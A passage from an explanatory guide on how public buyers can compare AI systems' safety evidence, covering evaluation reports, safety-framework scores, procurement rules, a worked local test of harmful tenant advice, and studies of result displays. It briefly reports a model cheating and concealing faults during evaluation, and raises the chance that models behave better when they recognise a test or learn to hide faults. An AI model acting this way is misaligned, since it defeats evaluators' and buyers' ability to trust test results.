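METR concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models, and that Sol could not fully automate AI research. The estimated range for Sol's time horizon, 5 to 11,400 hours, is too wide to support those conclusions. METR relied instead on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores from OpenAI, Sol's developer. Its conclusions may well be right, but they depend partly on the developer's own figures.

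METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected incidents of cheating and concealment by Sol and told METR about them, since this suggests that OpenAI would notice worse problems. METR adds that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it might have learned to hide them. This argument about detection is reasonable, but it means that neither a good result nor a bad one settles whether a model is safe. Under STREAM, testers must state what would overturn their conclusion, which is useful here because it commits them to a standard before they see the results.

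The o3 system card shows how the choice of test can hide a difference between models. OpenAI tested o3 and its predecessor, o1, on troubleshooting virology experiments, using an early version of the test in which the model picks one answer. Both scored 59%, which suggests no increase in risk. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues think the easier version may have been unable to distinguish the two models.

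A missing comparison can have the same effect. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro compared its chemistry and biology scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini came out ahead on three of the six tests and close on the other three. "Better than the last model" had left out the more alarming fact. (For one of the six, the experts had taken a harder version.)

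### Two assessments that rank companies differently

Assessments of companies can also disagree. Several AI developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

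Each criterion has a checklist and a seven-step scale from 0% to 100%, and "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". Two researchers divided the initial scoring between them, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency. The criteria have different weights, but the four dimensions count equally.

| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
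|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
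| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

The scores are low partly because the criteria describe an ideal drawn from much older industries. A company that matched the highest score any existing framework received on each criterion would still score only 54% overall, though that is three times the median of 18%.

Stelling and colleagues scored companies on what they had promised, whether or not they did it. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card despite a commitment to share evaluation results. A company could also score well for setting a danger threshold that was far too high. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

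Stelling and colleagues did the work at SaferAI, which had helped write G42's framework, and G42 came third. They disclose the connection and publish quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, so a sceptical reader can check G42's. Even if the marking was fair, a company helped by its future examiners would have a good idea of what they were looking for.

Five of these companies also appear in the broader AI Safety Index, and the two assessments rank nine of the ten possible pairs in the same order. They differ on Google DeepMind and Meta, with the index putting Google DeepMind well ahead. Stelling and colleagues explain that their study covers only explicit commitments in frameworks, while the index also considers factors such as safety research and model cards. Meta's framework had more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring released models, and Google DeepMind's left more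 to the company's discretion.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the index also grades frameworks separately and gives Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. The two assessments used different methods and examined evidence from different dates, and either could account for such a small gap. Meta's lead in the framework study is less than one percentage point and would disappear if the treatment of risks counted for about a third of the total instead of a quarter, so the study is better read as a tie.

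The two assessments agree more closely on the frameworks' weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that even the fuller frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. In the framework study, every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored zero on having an executive in charge of risk.

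The framework study is the better source on what Meta has promised, and the index is better on its wider safety practices. Neither shows how well an assistant built on a Meta model would protect a tenant's file.

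## Asking vendors for more and running one's own tests

B and D both met the housing office's minimum scores, and B scored higher than D on every reported measure. But those measures cover only refusals, manipulated instructions and privacy, not how often an assistant gives harmful advice, such as telling a tenant to stop paying rent when that could lead to eviction. The office can ask the vendors how often this happens or run its own test.

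### Turning a gap into a request

The office first has to find out what is missing, and a model's page on Evaluation Cards is a good place to start. According to the site's guide for policymakers, a missing safety result is a finding worth reporting, with the date, because the collection changes.

Asking a vendor whether its assistant is safe will probably produce a paragraph of reassurance. A more useful request has five parts.

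| Part | What the housing office could write |
|---|---|
| Property | Harmful advice, meaning a reply that could lead a tenant to lose a legal right, miss a deadline or stay in a dangerous home |
| Test | At least 300 tenants' questions, with the number of harmful replies, the scoring rules and the name of whoever did the scoring |
| Version | The release, filters and settings offered in the bid |
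| Acceptable result | A rate below 3%, with 95% confidence |
| No answer | By a stated date, the vendor must let the office run the test itself or leave the competition |

Buyers most often forget the last part. More than half of the vendor forms that Kuehnert and colleagues examined gave no performance results, and a vendor has little reason to add them if leaving them out has no consequences.

The office should rule out a vendor that gives no result for a minimum requirement and also refuses a test. Without either, it cannot know whether the assistant meets the requirement, whatever the reason for the vendor's silence. A missing result alone is a weaker reason to rule a vendor out, because a vendor with no result to give can still let the office test the assistant. If a vendor fears that competitors will see its figures, the office could accept a statement from an independent body that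 has checked them.

If the office has set no minimum for a property, it can use a cautious estimate and keep considering the vendor. A public buyer has to announce these rules before bids arrive and apply them to every bidder.

### What US federal agencies can demand

Federal agencies in the United States have a standard list of things to request when they buy a large language model. It comes from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), also known as memorandum M-26-04, names four items:

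- the acceptable use policy
- model, system or data cards
- guides for users
- a way for users to report bad outputs

This is a low bar for safety. The memorandum carries out an executive order on "woke AI", so it focuses on truthfulness and political neutrality. It says model cards often include risks and benchmark scores, but it sets no minimum content for them. An agency may, but need not, also ask for details of bias tests (both methods and results), output filters, and any changes a reseller has made, none of which is a privacy test.

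In the memorandum, OMB tells agencies to make the relevant requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, so that they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a breach. Agencies may also use the documents to compare bids if the request for proposals includes that as a criterion. OMB recognises that resellers often have less information than developers, and it advises agencies not to demand sensitive technical data where they can avoid it. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

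Hickok (2026) objects that it lets vendors evaluate themselves and does too little about existing contracts. The text supports the second complaint, since agencies need to change a current contract only "to the extent practicable", though they should do so before extending it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many federal agencies, has since gone further on testing. Its new contract clause lets the government run automated tests of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors, and suspend its use at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the clause applies to new GSA solicitations from 19 October 2026. The clause covers products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data.

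Contractors must also give notice of changes to the model. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that contractors remain responsible even when another company controls the model, so they may need matching promises from that company.

Neither document binds a city, but a housing office can copy the right to test, the notice of changes and the right to suspend into its own contract. Those terms would help the office more than another model card would.

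### How American hospitals lost a right to information

Hospitals had a right to more detailed information than federal agencies did, but the government has now withdrawn it. From January 2025, developers of federally certified health-record software had to give users 31 "source attributes" for any predictive tool the software offered, such as a sepsis alert. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these included who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, how well it performed, and how the developer would monitor it.

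The California Attorney General (2026) compared these attributes to a nutrition label. The federal health-technology office, ONC, had once promoted them. Its *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged clinicians to tell developers and their own leadership, "show me the source attributes!"

In October 2026, the same office issued a final rule, HTI-5, that removes both the attributes and developers' duty to manage the tools' risks, effective 28 December. The office argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that the paperwork discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for anti-discrimination rules.

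The first reason is a weak argument about buyers. A hospital's purchasing committee might read a card once, before signing a contract that lasts for years, and that would barely affect a count of how often clinicians opened it. Some public commenters on the rule similarly said that the real readers were governance, procurement and safety teams. Nonalgorithmic adds that the FDA's review of medical devices doesn't cover many of these tools. The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the requirement, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026).

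The change weakens hospitals' position in negotiations. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of a guide to governing AI in hospitals, could say that a vendor who would not supply the attributes was breaking federal certification requirements. Once the rule takes effect, a hospital can accuse such a vendor of breaking an obligation only if their contract requires the attributes.

Nonalgorithmic therefore recommends writing the 31 attributes into purchase agreements and requiring them again with every model update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a rural clinic has less bargaining power and may also have to pay. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports commenters' warnings that capabilities removed from certification could return as optional or premium features.

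The requirement could return in some form. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) notes that ONC may revisit AI oversight in its next rule, though it is unclear whether that would include new transparency duties.

### What European and state laws give a customer

Under the European Union's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that want to build it into their own products. The developer must also give the authorities a fuller technical file, including its evaluation results, when they ask for it. A company that sells a housing assistant is therefore entitled to some information from the model's developer, but the housing office that buys the finished product is not.

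For high-risk systems, the Act also requires providers to give customers instructions that state the system's accuracy and known risks. This requirement did not yet apply in late 2026. It would probably not cover an assistant that only answers tenants' questions, though it could cover one that helped decide who receives public benefits.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a report with each new model, including its intended uses and any restrictions. The largest developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. These are public, but developers send a state office their summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The Act defines a catastrophe as involving mass casualties or enormous financial damage, so a report can comply without mentioning whether the model gives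 bad housing advice.

### Designing a small local test

A vendor's answer, however full, usually describes the vendor's own cases. Hardy and colleagues cite a study of five AI tools in an American hospital, none of which did as well in use as its measured accuracy had led people to expect. A buyer can check for this with a small test based on its own work:

1. Draw 300 questions at random from those that tenants sent in the past year, and remove names and addresses. A random draw makes the result an estimate for the office's real work. If staff want to add especially risky questions, they should report those results separately.
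2. Define harmful advice in writing, with examples of borderline replies, before seeing any output.
3. Fix the pass mark and the number of cases.
4. Give every system the same questions, using the version in the bid and the same tenancy documents.
5. Have two members of staff score each reply without knowing which system wrote it, and a third settle disagreements.
6. Keep the questions from the vendors until the test is over.

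The request for proposals should announce the test and require trial access. Otherwise the office, like the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied, may have to sign a contract before it can use a paywalled system.

Only B and D need testing, because A and C have already failed a floor. This halves the work.

### How much 300 cases can show

Suppose first that an assistant gives no harmful advice in any of the 300 cases. A shortcut called the rule of three gives the highest true rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence:

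*Highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of cases without a failure*

For small rates, this is very close to the exact limit for a perfect score, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

If 300 test cases produce no harmful replies, the upper limit on the rate of harmful replies is 1%. If tenants ask 10,000 questions a year, the system could still give about 100 harmful replies a year.

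Each failure raises the limit.

| Harmful replies in 300 | Observed rate | Highest plausible rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 1.3% | Just over 3.0% |
| 12 | 4.0% | 6.4% |

The office required a rate below 3% with 95% confidence, so an assistant can give at most three harmful replies and still pass.

### B against D

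On the 300 local cases, B gives harmful advice 12 times and D three times.

| System | Harmful replies | Rate | 95% confidence interval | Requirement of less than 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 12 of 300 | 4% | 2.1% to 6.9% | Fails |
| D | 3 of 300 | 1% | 0.2% to 2.9% | Passes |

The office should buy D. No weighting of the three published scores could have put D first, because B was ahead on all of them.

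B's interval includes rates below 3%, so the test hasn't proved that B breaks the requirement. But the office asked for evidence that each assistant was safe enough, and B's measured rate was above 3% even before allowing for chance. D passed, though one more harmful reply would have ruled it out too.

The two intervals overlap slightly, between 2.1% and 2.9%, which leaves open the possibility that the assistants are equally good. The office can learn more by comparing them question by question, because both answered the same set. If B and D had answered different sets, B might just have received the harder one.

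| | D's reply was acceptable | D's reply was harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **B's reply was acceptable** | 287 | 1 |
| **B's reply was harmful** | 10 | 2 |

B and D differed on only 11 questions, with B alone failing ten and D alone failing one. If the assistants were equally good, B and D would be equally likely to be the one that failed each of these questions. A split of 10 to 1 or more lopsided, in either direction, would then happen only about 1.2% of the time. If each had been tested on a separate set of questions, with the same totals as here, the figure would be about 3%.

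Pairing also gives a more precise estimate of the gap. B's rate is three percentage points higher than D's, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.9 to 5.1 points for the paired results, compared with 0.5 to 5.5 for separate sets. The gain in precision depends on how often both assistants fail on the same question, and with no shared failures there would be almost no gain. With paired results, staff can also read the ten questions that only B got wrong. If all ten concern eviction notices, the vendor may be able to fix the fault, and a fresh set of questions could test the fix.

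If the office had not set a limit on harmful advice, it would have to decide whether D's advantage there was worth losing five points on refusals and two each on manipulated instructions and privacy. It should not invent a 3% limit after seeing the results, for the same reason it should not choose weights after seeing the scores.

### When another test is worth its price

A test is worth paying for only if it could change the choice. If the office would buy B whatever happened, the results would be interesting but useless for this purchase. Otherwise, the test pays for itself when

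*chance that it changes the choice × loss avoided by changing > cost of the test*

Suppose preparing the 300 questions takes 20 hours and scoring the 600 replies takes 60. At $40 an hour, the test costs $3,200. If tenants ask 10,000 questions a year, B would give about 300 more harmful replies than D. If putting each one right costs the office $50 on average, choosing D saves $15,000 a year.

The test is then worthwhile if the office thinks there is more than a 21% chance that it will reveal such a gap. For a three-year contract, a 7% chance is enough. These invented figures leave out the harm to the tenants, which would justify testing at even lower odds.

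A larger test can also be worth the money. An assistant whose true rate of harmful replies is 1% would have about a 35% chance of failing a 300-question test by giving more than three. With 600 questions, the same requirement allows ten harmful replies, and the chance of rejecting that assistant drops to about 4%. The larger test matters most when few candidates are left, because wrongly rejecting one could leave the office with nothing to buy.

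The office can save money by stopping an assistant's test at the fourth harmful reply, since the assistant can no longer pass. B would typically reach that point after about 100 questions. Stopping early wouldn't change the decision, but the office would have a much rougher estimate of B's rate of harmful replies and fewer paired results.

Small buyers can share the work of testing. Ten towns could each contribute 30 anonymised questions, agree on one definition of harmful advice, and divide the scoring. They would need to record the version and settings they tested, since a town with a different set-up could not rely on the result. A town with unusual tenancy rules should look separately at the questions about those rules, because a pooled average could hide poor results on them. The towns should replace some questions each year, in case vendors learn the old ones.

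The GovAI Coalition already gives American state and local governments a shared questionnaire for vendors. A shared set of test questions would let them check some of the vendors' answers.

### What a local test will miss

Three hundred questions are far too few to catch rare failures. If an assistant reveals a tenant's address to a stranger once in 10,000 replies, the test has about a 3% chance of catching it, yet the office should expect it to happen about once in a year of normal use. To find such faults, the office needs results from a much larger test, probably the vendor's. It can also prevent some of them by not giving the assistant access to addresses.

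Single-question tests also reveal little about how an assistant behaves in long conversations. One that gives good advice in its first reply may abandon that advice after forty angry messages, so the office would have to test some full conversations and count each one as a single case.

A model might also behave better during a test than in ordinary use, if it can tell the difference. Real questions sent through the normal channel, spelling mistakes included, should be harder to recognise as a test than neat invented ones, but they don't rule the problem out. A vendor could also give trial accounts a better version than paying customers receive. Even without any deception, an update after the purchase could change the assistant's behaviour.

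The office should therefore keep scoring a random sample of live replies. Fifty a month would make 600 in a year, enough to repeat the larger version of the test. Staff should also record every reply they correct.

Medicare's trial of AI for approving treatment requests shows what people can learn from such records. In Texas, Nonalgorithmic reports, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after human review. Reviewers therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not, or about 58%. These may have been errors by the AI, but a cautious program might also deliberately leave doubtful cases to people. People can ask which explanation is right only because both decisions were recorded.

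## Card and display designs tested as aids to choosing

One layout for a written summary of test results is better than another if it leads more people to pick the option that meets their stated needs. Suppose the housing office, before its local test, wants the best system that scores at least 75 on refusals, manipulated instructions and privacy, which makes B the right pick. A researcher could show the four systems to two groups of officials, each with a different layout, and count how many in each group pick B.

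If 60% of officials pick B with the old layout and 75% with the new one, such a study needs about 150 people per layout to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Most studies of AI documentation have measured things such as how confident people feel, which layout they like, or how well they explain a decision, rather than which system they choose. A design can do better on any of these measures without changing people's choices. More confidence can even be a bad sign, since someone who has missed a risk may feel surer than someone who has noticed it.

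### Risk reports written for a task

Few model cards have a usable risk section, so Rao and colleagues built RiskRAG, a program that drafts one. It collects the risks that developers listed on the cards of similar models and adds harms from recorded incidents involving the same kind of task. A language model then adapts these risks and harms to the model in question, matches each risk to likely uses, and suggests ways to reduce it. Risks that affect many uses, or that have already caused harm, come first.

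A developer still has to check the draft. Rao and colleagues compared the risks that the program first retrieves with those in 215 of the more popular cards. With the settings they chose, the program found 75% of the risks in the cards, but only 20% of the risks it retrieved matched a risk in the cards. Many of the others were probably real risks that the cards had left out, and a later step removes some that don't apply.

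Their main experiment asked 115 people to choose between models: 38 AI developers, 40 designers of user interfaces and 37 media professionals. One choice was between two models that describe photographs for a news website, and the other between two that write subtitles for broadcasts. For each pair, people went through the same steps:

1. They read short descriptions of both models and the intended use, picked one, and explained why.
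2. They read about an incident connected with that use, such as a speech model that invented violent language during pauses.
3. They read about the risks of both models, either in the original cards' risk sections or in RiskRAG reports.
4. They kept or changed their choice and explained it again.

Everybody used the original sections for one pair and RiskRAG for the other, in random order.

| | Developers | Designers | Media professionals |
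|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their choice, RiskRAG against original | 82% against 76% | 70% against 62% | No more often with RiskRAG |
| Gave better explanations with RiskRAG | Yes | Yes | Not significantly |
| Felt less confident after reading either report | Yes | Not significantly | Yes |
| Lost more confidence with RiskRAG | Not significantly | Not significantly | Not significantly |
| Preferred RiskRAG | 58% | 63% | 70% |

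The differences in the first row amount to two developers and three designers, far too few to rule out chance. Most people changed their choice whichever report they read, so the incident, or simply being invited to reconsider, may have caused most of the changes.

Rao and colleagues deliberately paired models with comparable strengths and risks, so neither pair had a right answer. This let them study how people reason, but the experiment can't show whether RiskRAG helps anyone choose a safer model, because switching models was neither an improvement nor a mistake.

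The explanations are better evidence in RiskRAG's favour. Three of the researchers counted the risks and remedies in each explanation, rated its argument from 1 to 5, and averaged the two counts and the rating. A report that lists more risks and remedies gives its readers more to write down, which can raise the counts. But the argument rating also rose significantly for developers and designers.

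The evidence that RiskRAG reduced confidence more than the other type of report is weaker than Rao and colleagues suggest. They connect the larger fall with more careful thinking, and some participants did write that they would proceed cautiously or test the model for bias first. But the test of whether the fall depended on the type of report (an interaction test) was not significant in any of the three groups. Reading about risks made developers and media professionals less confident, but it is unclear whether RiskRAG added to this.

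In an earlier trial, 50 developers wrote emails asking a manager to approve a chatbot for sorting job applicants, once with a RiskRAG report and once with an ordinary risk section. 74% preferred RiskRAG. On a five-point scale, they rated its coverage of risks at 4.46, against 3.40 for the ordinary section, and its advice on reducing risks at 4.08, against 3.08. They rated its relevance to the task, which the design was meant to improve, at 4.27, against 4.04, but this difference was not significant.

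The main argument for listing risks by task is therefore that it helps people reason better. It also helps buyers decide what to test. If a report on assistant B lists "gives wrong deadlines" under questions about eviction, the housing office knows to ask about eviction deadlines in its own test.

### A short card against a full report

Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Assessment Card*, tested a card that condenses a long report, whereas RiskRAG gives readers more information than they had before. The card describes what an AI system is for, its risk level under the European Union's AI Act, who benefits, who could be harmed and how the operator reduces that risk. It also covers the data and models behind the system and where to complain. Each phrase has at most 11 words, and a code links to the full report. One sample card describes an assistant that allocates housing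 benefit.

The experiment had 235 participants in the United States: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public who matched the population by age, sex and race. They considered two imaginary systems for a supermarket, one that takes payment by recognising customers' faces and one that reads number plates in the car park. Each person got a card for one system and a longer report for the other, with matching content, and wrote an email for or against each system. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

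| Average result (report / card) | Developers | Compliance experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the email, out of 5 | 2.17 / 3.53 | 2.31 / 3.59 | 1.91 / 2.92 |
| Arguments in the email | 2.61 / 3.53 | 2.95 / 3.26 | 1.57 / 2.34 |
| Time taken | 7 min 40 s / 6 min 5 s | 9 min 55 s / 7 min 24 s | 6 min 34 s / 5 min 26 s |
| Ease of use, out of 100 | 59 / 67 | 58 / 69 | 49 / 63 |
| Preferred the card | 58% | 58% | 70% |

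The effects were large enough that members of the public using the card wrote better emails, in less time, than developers or compliance experts using the full report.

But the card widened the gap in email quality between developers and the public from 0.26 points to 0.61. The public's emails improved least, by about 1.0 points, while the developers' improved by about 1.4. This happened even though ease of use improved most for the public, by 14 points, compared with 11 for compliance experts and 8 for developers. A buyer who gives the same card to a mixed panel should still expect some members to get more out of it than others.

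The scoring rules also favored the card. Emails earned high marks for a clear recommendation and for specific arguments about risks, data, benefits and safeguards, which the card sets out under headings. Bogucka and colleagues let each participant decide what to recommend and did not treat any recommendation as correct, so an email could score well while recommending a system that the supermarket should not use.

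Participants also judged one system at a time, while a buyer usually compares several. The figures on a card are hard to judge without others to compare them with, as Hsee found with music dictionaries. A set of cards would help only if all the vendors reported results from the same tests.

Some people distrusted the card because it was short. One developer found it so simple that they suspected something was missing. Bogucka and colleagues agree that a card can't replace a report when someone needs detailed evidence, such as proof that a system complies with the law.

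### Fewer measures and clearer marks

The best evidence that a simpler display changes choices comes from health care. In controlled experiments, Judith Hibbard, Ellen Peters and their colleagues varied how reports comparing health plans or hospitals presented quality. Showing fewer measures, ordering the options by quality, and adding symbols for good and bad results changed what people understood and chose. These studies come closer to the right standard than the AI studies do, because the researchers could see whether people picked the option with the better quality record.

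Peters, Hibbard and others described three experiments with hospital quality reports in a 2007 paper, *Less Is More in Presenting Quality Information to Consumers*. People understood more and chose better hospitals when a report omitted the less important details. It also helped if a higher number meant a better result, as with nurses per 100 patients instead of patients per nurse.

Safety results often break this last rule. A high refusal score is good but a high violation rate is bad, and a busy official could misread a table that contains both. Converting violation rates into the share of replies that met the standard makes the two systems look almost the same, with 99.45% for A and 98.55% for B instead of 0.55% and 1.45%. Counts may work better, such as 55 bad replies in 10,000 for A and 145 for B. Bogucka and colleagues cite evidence that people who are less comfortable with numbers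 understand risks better as "3 out of 10" than as "30%".

Colours and symbols need similar care. Bogucka and colleagues cite research in which red made people see more risk, while people shown orange and yellow together were unsure which meant more danger. Ticks create the same sharp boundaries as grades. Printing the score beside each tick avoids most of this problem but makes the table fuller.

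Simplifying a display also hides information, and whoever removes a measure decides for every reader that it doesn't matter. If a designer dropped the privacy column from the housing office's table, sorting the systems and adding ticks would make C seem a more obvious choice. With a cluttered table that included privacy, officials could still notice C's low score.

Bogucka and colleagues describe a test of AI model cards in which non-experts found the longer versions harder to understand, but the short version made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. A designer can offer both by putting a few measures on the front and the rest behind a link, though the extra detail helps only readers who open it.

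### Cards and leaderboards that users can adjust

A designer can let readers explore the results themselves instead of deciding what every reader needs. *Interactive Model Cards* (Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of such a card, built for a model that labels sentences as positive or negative in tone. Readers could type in their own sentences, upload their own data, and see how accurate the model was on text about different groups of people. The card showed a warning when a group had too few examples for a reliable figure.

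After consulting ten experts, the researchers interviewed 20 analysts who used such models at work but had no formal training in machine learning. After reading the model's standard card, almost half could not correctly explain what the model did. Four of them, for example, recognised that it classified text but could not predict its output. Eighteen of the 20 found the interactive card easier to read and understand.

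The procedure favoured the interactive card because the analysts read the standard card first and so already knew more about the model when they watched a demonstration of the new one. Many also credited the new card's layout, and some its plainer language. A standard card could have both without any interactive features.

The new card was less helpful on safety. It included ready-made sentences for checking how the model handled sensitive subjects, but only four analysts thought such features could prompt discussion. Two worried that more guidance on ethics and safety would give readers a false sense of security. One said they would open six or seven cards at once, mainly to rule out unsuitable models. This fits the evidence that summaries influence people most when they are narrowing down a list. But the analysts saw only one model, so the study did not measure any choices.

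In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to a whole leaderboard. They took 135,634 votes that LMArena visitors cast on 53 models between April and July 2025, and sorted the visitors' questions by topic. About 30% concerned programming and AI, so the overall ranking was weighted towards what software developers wanted.

The ranking varied considerably by topic. MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall but first in mathematics. None of Anthropic's eight Claude models made the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for processing and analysing data. Some votes also carried little information. More than 1,000 questions were simple greetings, and voters still picked a winner for 79% of them. When one answer to a mathematics question was right and the other wrong, according to two AI judges, voters chose the right one only 74% of the time.

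Jung and colleagues then built an interface that lets people select the topics they care about, give some double weight, and see how the ranking changes. People can also view the questions behind a score. Ten people with experience of AI models each used the interface in a 45-minute interview to pick one of ten models for a particular job.

Several people used the display with care. One ignored a model's 100% win rate in mathematics teaching because it was based on few votes. Another added related topics until the sample was large enough to trust. A third had thought a Claude model was best but found that a Gemini model did better on the chosen topics. People who see only an overall ranking can't make these checks.

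The study had no comparison group and no right answers to judge choices against, so it shows how people might use such a tool but very little about whether it helps them choose better. One participant felt more confident after reading examples of why a model had won, but examples can also reassure people who are wrong. Jung and colleagues warn that users may build narrow goals, misunderstandings or their organisation's biases into their settings.

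Adjustable weights also make it easy to justify a decision already made, since an official with a slider could find weights that favour their preferred system within seconds. A designer could prevent some of this by hiding the ranking until users have set their weights and recording any later changes. People who can't name their weights could use preference sampling instead.

Changing the weights can't supply missing results either. Jung and colleagues rank models only by how often voters preferred each model's answers, so the housing office would still need a privacy measurement.

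### When an AI agent does the choosing

Some buyers may ask an AI agent, a program that can browse and buy things for its user, to make the comparison. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials in a simulated online shop. In each trial, an agent looked at two similar products and put one in the basket. The researchers sometimes added a persuasive line to one of the product pages, such as a claim that the product was a best seller. For comparison, 30 people each made 50 choices from the same pairs.

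| Feature of a product | Effect on people's choices (percentage points) | Middle result of the 17 models | Range across the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher customer rating | 5.0 (not significant) | 48.8 | 2.9 to 81.2 |
| Lower price | 9.4 (not significant) | 24.2 | −0.9 to 34.3 |
| Persuasive line | 9.9 | 8.8 | −4.0 to 37.2 |
| Viewed first | 4.0 (not significant) | 2.2 | −35.4 to 88.8 |

Most agents followed ratings and prices much more closely than people did. The paper's claim that agents were also more susceptible than people to persuasive lines holds for only about half of the models in these trials. The lines had more effect on agents when the two products had the same rating and price, raising one model's chance of picking the promoted product by 62 percentage points. That version had no human participants.

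The agents had no instructions about what the user wanted, so picking a better-rated product at a similar price was sensible. Choosing by order is harder to defend. GPT-4.1 Nano almost always bought the first product it saw, and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose the second.

The most effective line described the product as the top pick of Wirecutter, a review site. That line works much like a badge, so a safety badge might also strongly influence an agent choosing among AI systems, even if the badge were weak evidence of safety.

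Telling agents what the user wanted strongly affected their choices. Persuasive lines that cited experts had almost no influence on agents told that the user didn't trust experts, but agents told that the user valued expert advice followed those lines almost every time and largely ignored ratings and prices. Cherep and colleagues compare these preferences to switches. An agent told only that privacy matters most might therefore pick the system with the best privacy score, even if that system is easy to trick. Setting a minimum score for each property would be a more precise instruction, though the experiments did not test that.

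*PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) studied how to present a warning to an agent. Five models needed one fact, such as the terminal where a passenger would land, to finish a task. They could ask the user, look at a public page or open a private account, and all three gave the same answer. The main experiment labelled how intrusive each source was with the words "minimal", "low" and "extreme", and a further comparison used numerical scores.

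| What the agent received | Share of successful runs in which it opened the private account |
|---|---|
| No guidance | 30% |
| An instruction to protect privacy | 29% |
| Word labels | 23% |
| The instruction and the labels | 15% |

An instruction alone barely helped on average, probably in part because the agents had to work out which source was intrusive. Labels helped more, and combining them with an instruction halved the use of private accounts. The agents were choosing where to look up a fact, which is much simpler than choosing an AI system. Still, a buyer who uses an agent could reasonably give it both clearly labelled results and an instruction on how to use them.

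### The designs in order of evidence

No design for comparing AI systems has yet clearly led more people to pick the system that meets their stated needs. The table starts with the designs that have the strongest evidence and ends with proposals.

| Design | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Few measures, options in order of quality, and marks for good and bad | Controlled experiments on choices of health plans and hospitals | Tested, but not on AI systems |
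| Short card linked to a full report | 235 people wrote better emails in less time | Tested on arguments for or against one system |
| Risks listed by task | 115 people chose between models, and two of the three groups explained their choices better | Tested where no choice was right or wrong |
| Weights that users can adjust | Interviews with ten people | Early trial without a comparison group |
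| Tiers instead of exact ranks | College ranks stopped affecting applications when a magazine listed colleges alphabetically | Proposal |
| Visible blanks for untested properties | Players in a laboratory game were too trusting when others withheld information | Proposal |
| Floors shown apart from averages | Arithmetic shows that an average can hide a serious weakness | Proposal |

There are good reasons for the last three designs, but the evidence is about the problems they are meant to solve, not whether they solve them. For example, a blank might alert officials to a missing test, or they might overlook it as they would an absent column.

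A display for the housing office could combine several of these designs. The next table shows what officials would have seen before the local test, with a minimum of 75 on every measure.

| System | Meets the three published floors? | Harmful requests refused | Resistance to manipulated instructions | Privacy | Harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Yes | 85 | 82 | 82 | Not tested |
| D | Yes | 80 | 80 | 80 | Not tested |
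| A | No | 98 | 60 (below floor) | 94 | Not tested |
| C | No | 90 | 89 | 64 (below floor) | Not tested |

A has the highest average, but this layout puts it below both systems that meet the floors. It also keeps the exact scores, so a reader can tell a near miss from a bad failure. The last column doesn't help anyone choose between B and D, but it gives the office a reason to run the test that later favoured D. If a vendor has a result and won't publish it, the cell should read "withheld" instead.

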